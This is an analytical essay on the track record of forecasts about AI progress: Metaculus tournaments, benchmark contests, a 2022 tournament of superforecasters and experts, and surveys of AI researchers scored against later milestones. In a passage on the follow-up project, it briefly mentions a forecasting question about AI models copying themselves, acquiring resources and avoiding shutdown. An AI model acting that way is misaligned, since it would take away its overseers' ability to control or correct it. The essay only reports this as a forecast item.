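| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Weighted, AI | All questions | Community, all | Weighted, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
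| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 0 | – | – | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

On AI questions, the community prediction is less accurate further from resolution, and a year out it is no better than giving every question a 50% chance, while the weighted prediction is more accurate further out on the same questions. Both trends could easily be due to chance. If one of the 13 questions in the one-year row had resolved against an 80% forecast instead of in line with it, the average score would have risen by almost 0.05, most of the gap between the community's scores at resolution and a year out. The rows also cover different questions, because a question that ran for three months has no forecast from a year before it resolved. Since the figures include every question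 that had resolved by then, early-resolution bias may also affect them.

The unresolved questions are a bigger limitation. Grilo counted 199 questions in the category, with an average of 30 years between opening and resolution, and only 50 had resolved. The record on AI therefore comes from the shorter-term questions that Metaculus users were forecasting. It also mixes subjects, from export bans to the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus warns that a good record across all of them would not guarantee accuracy on a particular question, such as when general AI will arrive.

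### The AI Progress Tournament

In a 2023 study for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, Javier Prieto scored the forecasts in a tournament that the foundation had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament offered cash prizes and had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. They covered scores on AI benchmarks, computing power, the number of new papers in various fields, and economic indicators such as share prices.

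Prieto calculated a log score for the weighted prediction at the moment each question closed. In Metaculus' version, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the question's range scores zero, and higher is better. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had done slightly better than chance.

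Mühlbacher objected to both comparisons. Most Metaculus questions close shortly before the answer is known, but many in this tournament closed more than a year before (32 of the 69 in Prieto's data). Scoring at closing time therefore compares forecasts made a year or two ahead with forecasts made just before resolution, and some of the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 may be due to horizon rather than subject. Mühlbacher would have preferred to average each question's score over the time it was open, though he expected broadly similar results.

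He also objected that 70% is a better result than it sounds. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the eleven possible totals only two times in three, because unlikely totals such as 2 and 12 sometimes come up.

The choice of questions probably also matters. In an earlier and smaller Metaculus series on AI, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 numeric questions.

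Prieto then tested whether scores fell as the horizon grew, and found no change. The 95% interval for the slope ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day. Over a year, those bounds amount to a change of 0.73 in either direction, which is more than the average score. The data are therefore compatible with forecasts losing their entire advantage over an even spread when the horizon is a year longer, or doubling it.

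Prieto's question-by-question data fall into three groups:

| Days from close to resolution | Questions | Mean log score | Median log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120–298 | 26 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 307–373 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 670–735 | 23 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The pattern depends on two questions about how much graphics card performance a dollar would buy. A shortage pushed up prices, and the forecasts were 1.5 times too high in June 2021 and three times too high in January 2022. Without these questions, the means would decline steadily, from 1.18 to 0.84 to 0.73. There is no good reason to drop them, since shortages are part of what forecasters have to deal with. But because the null result depends on two questions affected by the same price spike, it can't rule out a real decline over two years, and it provides no evidence about what happens over ten years.

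The log score also hides some of the loss of accuracy, because it rewards forecasters for knowing how uncertain they should be. For example, on COCO, a test of how well programs find objects in photographs, forecasters looking four months ahead expected almost no change in the record and put half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6. A new paper then raised the record to 58.7, and they scored −2.61. For a date 22 months ahead, they put half of their probability between 60.9 and 66.2, the record reached 65.4, and they scored −0.17. Their median missed by more on the longer question, but they scored better because their wider range included the result.

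Comparing forecasts of the same quantity at different distances shows the loss of accuracy more directly. Six of the series counted new preprints in a field of AI research, and five of them have results at all three distances. The table shows how far the median forecast was above the true number for each of those five.

| Field | About 4 months | About 10 months | About 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
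| Computer vision | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Language processing | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| Few-shot learning | 0% | 10% | 9% |
| AI safety and interpretability | −1% | 3% | 18% |

The errors grew with time to resolution in every field except few-shot learning, where they levelled off after ten months. Part of this increase comes from how the questions were set up, because about a third of the papers in the shortest period had already appeared when the questions closed. The errors in the five fields also aren't independent, since forecasters predicted exponential growth in all of them and growth slowed.

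Open Philanthropy reports no overall bias towards faster or slower progress across all 69 questions, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, the number of papers and perhaps economic indicators. On 15 of the 32 benchmark questions in Prieto's data, the result was better than the forecasters' 75th percentile, compared with the 8 expected from well-calibrated forecasts. In 2021, Dillon had found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did.

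This may mean that AI was advancing faster on tests than in its effects on the world, though Prieto doubts that the questions can support that conclusion. The supercomputers in the tournament mostly run scientific simulations, and some have none of the graphics chips used for AI. The number of papers in a six-month period depends on when the big conferences fall.

### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU

Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks even more badly in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, set up in 2021. He paid for forecasts on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, of the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of hard high-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions at school, university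 and professional level. The other two tested video recognition and resistance to images altered to fool a program.

At the time, the best system solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The researchers who built the benchmark thought that larger models would not get much further without new algorithms. The Hypermind forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022 (a figure also given in the web article *AI's bewildering rate of change*) and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high, but assumed that the forecasters were right.

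A Google model then scored 50.3% in time for the first deadline. Forecasters had expected this progress to take four years, but it took one. The result was far outside their prediction intervals, according to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt (2022) also gave a talk about the miss, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* Forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU and video recognition too, and overestimated it only on the altered images.

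Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made the miss look worse. One contestant thought a wider forecast might have covered the MMLU result, but that the MATH result of 50.3% would very probably still have been above their 95th percentile.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts for MATH and MMLU a year ahead, and Metaculus users forecast the same questions. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares these forecasts with those of Hypermind forecasters and of the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on both benchmarks. Metaculus and Steinhardt did best, and he judged both to be well calibrated. Metaculus's median forecast for MMLU was still slightly low, at 83% against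 GPT-4's 86.4%, according to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

Two benchmarks in one year are a very small test of calibration, but the contest shows how much accuracy can vary at the same horizon. The 2021 forecasts for 2022 and the 2022 forecasts for 2023 were both made about a year ahead, but the first set missed by a factor of four and the best of the second came close. The later forecasters had seen the jump on MATH and knew that such jumps were possible. Error at one year seems to have depended mostly on whether a jump occurred that year, so it is hard to tell from a few results how fast accuracy declines.

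### The Our World in Data tournament

In 2022 Metaculus began a tournament much better suited to studying how accuracy changes with horizon. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023), forecasters predicted the values of the same 30 series from Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, or 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. As in ForecastBench, the fixed dates rule out early-resolution bias.

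About 20 professional forecasters, from the most accurate 2% on Metaculus, answered 20 of the questions. The public could answer all 30, and each question drew 19 people on average. The accuracy prizes, $8,000 for each date, covered only 2023 and 2025. Metaculus rewarded good comments for the later dates, which run to 2122, because today's forecasters could not collect an accuracy prize that far in the future.

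Most of the questions resolve as Ambiguous if humanity goes extinct or no longer has a developed society. The forecasts for 2122 therefore mostly apply to a world where neither has happened. The question about world population is an exception, and forecasters gave a 16% chance of fewer than 500 million people in 2122.

Three of the series concern AI or computing. One is the speed of the fastest supercomputer, which Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2026) takes from the TOP500 project's records of a standard test. The table gives this speed in exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second). Another is the most computation used to train any AI model, measured in total operations (FLOP).

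| | Professionals' median | Public forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer, 2023 (exaFLOPS) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2025 (exaFLOPS) | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest training run, 2023 (10²⁴ FLOP) | 6.5 | 13 | about 50 |
| Largest training run, 2025 (10²⁴ FLOP) | 29 | 66 | about 500 |

(The forecasts are a language model's reading of the report's charts, but they fit the growth rates that the forecasters give in its text.)

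The outcomes for training runs are Epoch AI's estimates, because companies rarely publish the figure. The 2023 estimate is for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the 2025 estimate is for xAI's Grok 4. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* lists Grok 4 as the largest model known when that question opened.

Both groups were less accurate at three years than at one on both series. The professionals' supercomputer forecast was 1.3 times too high for 2023 and 2.3 times too high for 2025. Their forecast for training runs was about 8 times too low for 2023 and about 17 times too low for 2025. Differences in subject cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because each comparison is within one series. But there are only two series, and an error in the assumed growth rate compounds every year, so the forecast error was almost certain to grow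 after the first miss.

The forecasters' comments show where the growth rates came from. For supercomputers, one professional started from the record of 1.1 exaFLOPS and assumed growth of 53% a year, the average from 2011 to 2022, to reach 3.9 exaFLOPS by 2025. Actual growth was only about 18% a year. For AI training, Metaculus reports that forecasters expected computation to double about every ten months for the next few years. It grew tenfold between the two outcomes in the table, doubling about every seven months.

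In both cases, forecasters were extending a trend, which is sensible, but they had to choose which trend to extend. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cites a 2018 OpenAI estimate that computation for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, and a later study of a broader set of models that put the doubling time at about six months for 2012 to 2022. Forecasters in the AI Progress Tournament overestimated the largest training run as of February 2023 by 81%. A year or two after they made those forecasts, users of the same site made forecasts that turned out far too low. It would be a mistake to treat either error as a lasting bias and correct for it.

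The third series, yearly investment in AI companies, is hard to score because which forecast looks better depends on the definition used. For 2025, the professionals' median was about $340 billion and the public's about $490 billion, in 2021 dollars. Stanford's AI Index puts that year's private investment at about $345 billion and all corporate investment, which includes mergers and acquisitions, at about $582 billion, neither adjusted for inflation. The forecasters had anticipated problems with definitions, and expected that by 2052 "AI company" might mean almost anything.

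The tournament's ten-year forecasts do not resolve until 2032, but an older question gives some idea of how a longer forecast is doing. In Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021), the community's median for June 2030 is 49.9 exaFLOPS, with half of the probability between 20 and 114. The record was 1.8 exaFLOPS in November 2025 and would have to double every year to reach the median. Even to reach 20, it would have to grow by about 70% a year, which is close to the average from 1993 to 2022 but several times faster than in the three years to 2025.

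## Superforecasters and experts three years after the 2022 tournament

The Our World in Data tournament compared skilled forecasters with the public, while the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (June to October 2022) compared them with specialists on questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Its organisers also wanted to know whether people who forecast the next two years well have different views about the rest of the century. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, argues that debates about the long term tend to stall because nobody can reliably weigh the competing claims. A link between short-run accuracy and one side of a debate would be some evidence for weighing them.

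### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are almost certainly swapped, because the post's own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI risk. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

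Neither group was a random sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A finding quoted in the same comments is that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes a bias among the superforecasters too. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he says three of them declined to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

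Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw the forecasts of other teams. At each stage they could revise their forecasts and had to explain them. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions in all. The institute probably reached its total of 172 by counting each date separately, since many questions covered 2024, 2030 and 2050.

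The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions. For later dates they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants earn more the more closely they predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard about questions that nobody can check for decades, but it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions.

Too few people gave both early and late forecasts on the shorter-run questions for the organisers to compare the two sets, which Karger calls a flaw. Participants made their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the results measure accuracy at a horizon of about two years and can't yet show how accuracy changes with horizon.

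### AI benchmarks and climate technology

Both groups underestimated progress on QuALITY, a test of how well a system understands long passages, as well as on MATH and MMLU. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems achieved on all three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
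| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These percentages are most likely the chances that each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, even a well-calibrated forecaster would see a score in the top 10% of their forecast range one time in ten, so a low percentage doesn't always mean a bad forecast. The experts' forecast for QuALITY was fine, and their other two were only a little low. The superforecasters did worse. A calibrated forecaster would be as surprised as they were on MATH or MMLU only about once in every 11 to 14 questions.

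If the three benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 0.1% chance of three surprises as large as the superforecasters', and a 2% chance of three as large as the experts'. But they are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all three scores. They are closer to one surprise measured three times. (Adding AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which surprised both groups even more, brings the averages to 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.)

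The experts' lead on AI also depends on a small number of people, since most participants answered only some of the shorter-run questions.

The written arguments give some idea of why the forecasts were too low. According to Hadshar, some teams doubted that models would keep improving as developers made them larger and thought further progress would need new breakthroughs. Others pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

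Forecasters were also cautious about spending on AI. For the most expensive training run by 2024, superforecasters expected about $35 million and AI experts about $65 million. Karger said in September 2024 that both figures would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending to grow 6% to 11% a year, and a broader group of experts 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34% to 91%. At 11% a year, spending nearly doubles in six years, and at 34% it grows almost sixfold. Even if growth only matches Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the forecasts for 2030 will miss by much more than those for 2024.

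On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error.

| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity ($ per kg) | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The fields may differ because a laboratory can release a better model within months, while a carbon capture plant takes years to finance and build. Raising every forecast of technological progress to correct for the misses on AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

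### Overall accuracy and simple baselines

Despite their record on politics and economics, superforecasters were only about as accurate across all 38 questions as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

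Both groups scored far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Skill may not explain the whole gap, because the tournament's participants also had months to work, could debate with teammates and could win prizes.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly and kept to their trends.

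The first reason has as much to do with scoring as with forecasting. Suppose twenty questions are each about a different disaster with a true chance of 3%. A forecaster who knows this answers 3% every time, while the "no change" rule gives 0%. There is a 54% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009. If one disaster happens, the forecaster gets 0.048, which is better than the rule's 0.050. So the rule beats the forecaster more often than not, even though the forecaster does better on average over many such sets of questions. The tournament provides only one set.

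For slow-moving quantities, extending the trend is a good forecast until the trend breaks, and forecasters can only beat it if they have some idea of when that will happen. But the "no change" baseline must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. A tie with the baselines over all 38 questions is therefore a poor guide to how useful the participants' AI forecasts were.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat a forecast that extended the existing trend. Taking a median cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

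### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

Superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about the distant future than about the next two years. At the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few participants had changed their minds during four months of discussion. If the people who forecast 2024 most accurately had mostly been on one side, that would have been a reason to give that side more weight.

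The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. All of the correlations were close to zero.

Karger had predicted a "muddy picture" in the 2024 interview. The organisers had already compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found that their median short-run forecasts were very similar. Because the forecasts were so close, the outcomes provide little evidence about which group is right.

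A correlation near zero in these data also doesn't mean that there is no link. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Moreover, a score on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Here reliability is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as only 0.15, and this test could easily miss it.

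More participants would make chance correlations smaller, but they would all still be scored on the same 38 outcomes. If language models had improved more slowly, people who expected slow progress would have scored better, and the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about AI risk might have been different. Many of the questions were about subjects other than AI, and someone who is right about the price of hydrogen is not necessarily a good judge of AI. The result makes a strong link between measured accuracy and risk estimates unlikely, but a moderate link between risk estimates and actual forecasting skill is still possible.

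Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted other participants' forecasts, had seemed to support the lower estimates of risk, because people with higher scores in both groups gave lower estimates. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. The participants who were most accurate on the 38 questions did not give lower estimates of risk, so the first results provide no extra support for the lower estimates.

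Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer one of two competing explanations for why people who agreed about 2024 disagreed so much about 2100. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them, and support this with the finding that the same participants overestimated how worried others were about the long run. However, this only shows that those participants misjudged other people's opinions, and they could still be right about AI. The lack of feedback also protects confident sceptics from embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

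Karger gave a less critical explanation in his interview. The early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people can expect very different futures and still agree about the next two years. They may also disagree more about AI's effects on the world than about its capabilities, in which case a correct forecast of a MATH score would do little to settle their disagreement. AI experts, for example, gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

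In a follow-up project, the institute asked 22 people from opposite sides of the AI risk debate which events by 2030 would change their minds. The two sides' estimates of AI risk by 2100 were about 25 percentage points apart. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they still largely disagreed, and they expected the answer to even the most informative question to narrow the gap by only about one point on average. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. People may change their minds more or less than they expect.

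### What the 2030 questions will add

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. Some cover the same subjects as the first group, including the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. Comparing the errors at two and eight years will show how accuracy changes with time to resolution when the subject and forecasters stay the same.

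Other questions cover economic measures such as US spending on computer research, software and information services' share of US output, and the labour force participation rate in rich countries. These measures bear more directly on the long-run dispute than benchmark scores do, although many things besides AI affect them.

Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have only a slight advantage, having given that outcome 99% against the experts' 91%. A tally made before the deadline would also favour the experts, because the question can resolve early only as a "yes" (early-resolution bias).

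The forecasts of disaster by 2030 will probably be even less useful for comparing the two groups. AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by then, and superforecasters gave 0.01%. If there is no catastrophe, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of 1.003 to 1.

The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well at five to eight years have different views on long-term risk. That will be a better test than the first if the participants' forecasts for 2030 differ more than their forecasts for 2024 did.

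## Surveys of AI researchers, checked against later milestones

In the 2022 tournament, experts forecast AI benchmark scores about two years ahead. The large surveys of AI researchers, which began in 2016, include forecasts much further ahead, and the first ten-year forecasts reached their end date in mid-2026. The survey forecasts are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores because most are about tasks such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and no official figure settles whether AI can do them.

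### What the researchers forecast

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of 32 milestones, from beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds to writing a New York Times bestseller. Each respondent forecast four of them, chosen at random. As in the later surveys, half the respondents gave dates for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. The first group's median answers for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 years for a 50% chance and 10 years for a 90% chance. The second group's median answers were a 55% chance within 10 years, 95% within 20 years and 99% within 50 years.

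Each median is based on few answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 data and ran a similar survey in 2019. Their tables show that only 14 people gave dates for the laundry task in 2016, with dates for a 50% chance ranging from one to 100 years away. Eighteen people gave dates for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, and those ranged from 5 to 1,000 years away.

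### Nine milestones expected, ten met

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 forecasts against what AI could do by February 2023. Levermore used only the group that gave dates, because the other group's earliest forecasts were for 2026. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore took the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023, a year later.

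By this count, the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have happened, and ten had. The ten included winning at poker, transcribing speech in noisy places and answering factual questions using the internet. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

Levermore rounded down to get each task's probability at 5.5 years, so a task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%. The exceptions were four tasks with less than a 10% chance, which Levermore rounded up to 10%. This left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%. AI had achieved six of the 24 tasks at 10%, and those six account for about 70% of the total error.

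Levermore thought the rounding penalised the researchers unfairly, but it made almost no difference to their score. Drawing straight lines between each task's stated points gives a Brier score of 0.22 and an expected total of 9.2 milestones.

Giving every task the base rate of 31% would also have scored 0.21, though nobody knew the base rate in 2016. The forecasts did contain some information about which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly swapped the forecasts between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. That result came from a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

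Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Moving every date 1.5 times further away worsened the score to 0.27, and moving every date 1.5 times closer worsened it to 0.29. The rounding does matter here, because more than half of the tasks had their 10% or 50% mark at exactly five years, just inside the cut-off, so a small shift moves many of them across a boundary. With straight lines instead of rounding, the scores are 0.23 for the later dates, 0.25 for the earlier ones and 0.22 for the original dates. If one of the ten successes, a task about learning to sort long lists of numbers, had counted as a failure, the later dates would have scored slightly better than the researchers' own.

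Some errors also cancelled out in the totals of nine tasks expected and ten met. Levermore noted that AI had advanced faster than forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The next table sorts the 32 tasks by type, with straight-line estimates of how many the researchers expected to be met.

| Type of task | Tasks | Expected | Judged met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
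| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Controlling robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Translation and telephone banking | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Answering questions, explaining, writing prose and code | 7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Images, speech and music | 7 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Mathematics, physics and sorting | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The groups are small. Less than one success was expected among the three robot tasks, so zero successes is no evidence of a mistake. The contrast between games and writing is larger. A forecaster who was right about the overall pace of AI could still have been badly wrong about what AI would be good at, and the total of ten would not have shown it.

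### Feasible, achieved and disputed

Levermore expected the count of ten to be a little low, because laboratories may not have attempted or disclosed everything they could do, and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15.

Angry Birds was one of the tasks that the 2016 respondents expected AI to master soonest. Their median forecast gave it a 90% chance within six years, but AI had still not beaten the best human players by February 2023. Most winners of the annual AI competition had come from universities, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large company had made a serious attempt. The forecast was right if a large company could have succeeded within a year. The competition's organisers suspected that the game was still beyond current methods, which would make the forecast wrong, but nobody can tell which is true unless a large company seriously tries.

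Other verdicts depend on how one reads the question. The Python milestone asked for code that sorts a list, from a system "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models can do this easily, but they have trained on public code containing many sorting programs. Levermore counted the milestone as met, but a stricter reader could count it as unmet, which would improve the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. Levermore counted the high-school history essay as unmet in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Zhang and colleagues had written a year earlier that it might already be feasible but that nobody seemed to have tested it. Counting it as met would worsen the score to 0.24.

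Zhang and colleagues made their own count and reached quite different verdicts. They judged that AI had met two of the 2016 milestones by 1 January 2022. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in July 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the full set of Atari games in March 2020. The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.9 milestones would be met by 1 January 2022, with a 95% range of one to seven. Two was fewer than expected, but chance could easily explain the difference.

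Zhang and colleagues give 2016 dates for twenty of the milestones, and Levermore counted five of those twenty as met. Poker is the only milestone that both counted as met. The thirteen months between the two counts may explain some of the difference, but they can't explain the disagreement over Atari, which Levermore listed as unmet three years after Agent57.

To make scoring easier, Zhang and colleagues changed the question in their 2019 survey to ask when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". Scorers no longer have to guess what a laboratory could have done, but the answer now depends on whether anyone tries to reach the milestone.

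### How the wording changes the forecast

Researchers who were asked for the date when a task would be feasible expected most tasks sooner than those who were asked for the probability that it would be feasible within a given number of years. The two questions should lead to the same forecast, since a researcher who thinks a task has a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years can use that estimate to answer either one.

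The table compares the two groups' median forecasts for mid-2026, ten years after the survey. Some of the probabilities for the group that gave dates are linear interpolations between two answers.

| Task | Year of 50% chance | Chance by 2026, group that gave dates | Chance by 2026, group that gave probabilities | Judged met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 50% | 50% | Yes |
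| High-school history essay | 2023 | 65% | 25% | No |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 90% | 40% | No |
| Song good enough for the US top forty | 2026 | 50% | 28% | No |
| Folding laundry | 2021 | 90% | 55% | No |
| Robot winning a 5 km race against the fastest people | 2026 | 50% | 30% | No |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 7% | 5% | No |
| Proving publishable theorems | 2066 | 10% | 5% | No |

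Two random halves of the same population gave essay forecasts that can't both be reasonable. One half gave AI a 50% chance of writing a good essay by 2023, and the other gave it a 25% chance by 2026.

Across all 32 milestones, forecasts from the group that gave dates imply that about 18 would be feasible by mid-2026, while those from the group that gave probabilities imply about 13. The first group gave at least an even chance to 28 milestones and the second to only 16. If 18 turn out to be feasible, the researchers would look well calibrated when scored on the dates but too pessimistic when scored on the probabilities. Levermore's finding that the researchers had the overall pace about right applies only to the group that gave dates.

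The effect does not appear on every task. AI Impacts described it as consistent, but Levermore disputed this after checking ten tasks. For fifteen tasks, the first group's median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away. The second group put the ten-year chance below 50% on seven of these tasks, at exactly 50% on five, and above 50% on three. The two groups differ most on the tasks that the first group expected soonest, such as laundry and telephone banking.

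The same effect appeared in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues asked about human-level AI. People who gave dates expected the wait to be about 57% as long as the others did. (The paper says 57% less time, but the effect is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which makes the wait 43% shorter.) Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that earlier research gave no clear guidance, so the survey's organisers averaged the results from the two.

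A second change of wording has a much larger effect on the longest forecasts. In 2016, some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others forecast the automation of several specific jobs and then of all occupations. Among those who gave dates, the median for a 50% chance was 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can do every job, so all occupations should be automatable no later than all tasks. The inconsistency persisted in the 2023 survey, where Sarma and colleagues put the gap at more than 69 years. If both events happened in the same year, at least one of the two forecasts would be off by decades, however much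 the researchers know about AI.

### Turning the answers into one date

The date a survey reports also depends on the statistical method. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement. The organisers of the 2016 survey averaged the curves. Two numbers define each curve, and Zhang and colleagues took the median of each number across respondents, which reduces the influence of outlying answers.

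The first three columns of dates below come from the 2016 survey and show the time by which respondents thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The last column comes from the 2019 survey.

| Task | Median date given | Averaged curves | Median curve | 2019 survey, median curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | – |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2025 | 2033 | 2024 |
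| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2024 | 2031 | 2028 |
| Top forty song | 2026 | 2027 | 2038 | 2031 |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2050 | 2059 | 2030 |
| Proving publishable theorems | 2066 | 2059 | 2056 | 2044 |

(The first column uses only the people who gave dates, while the others combine both groups.)

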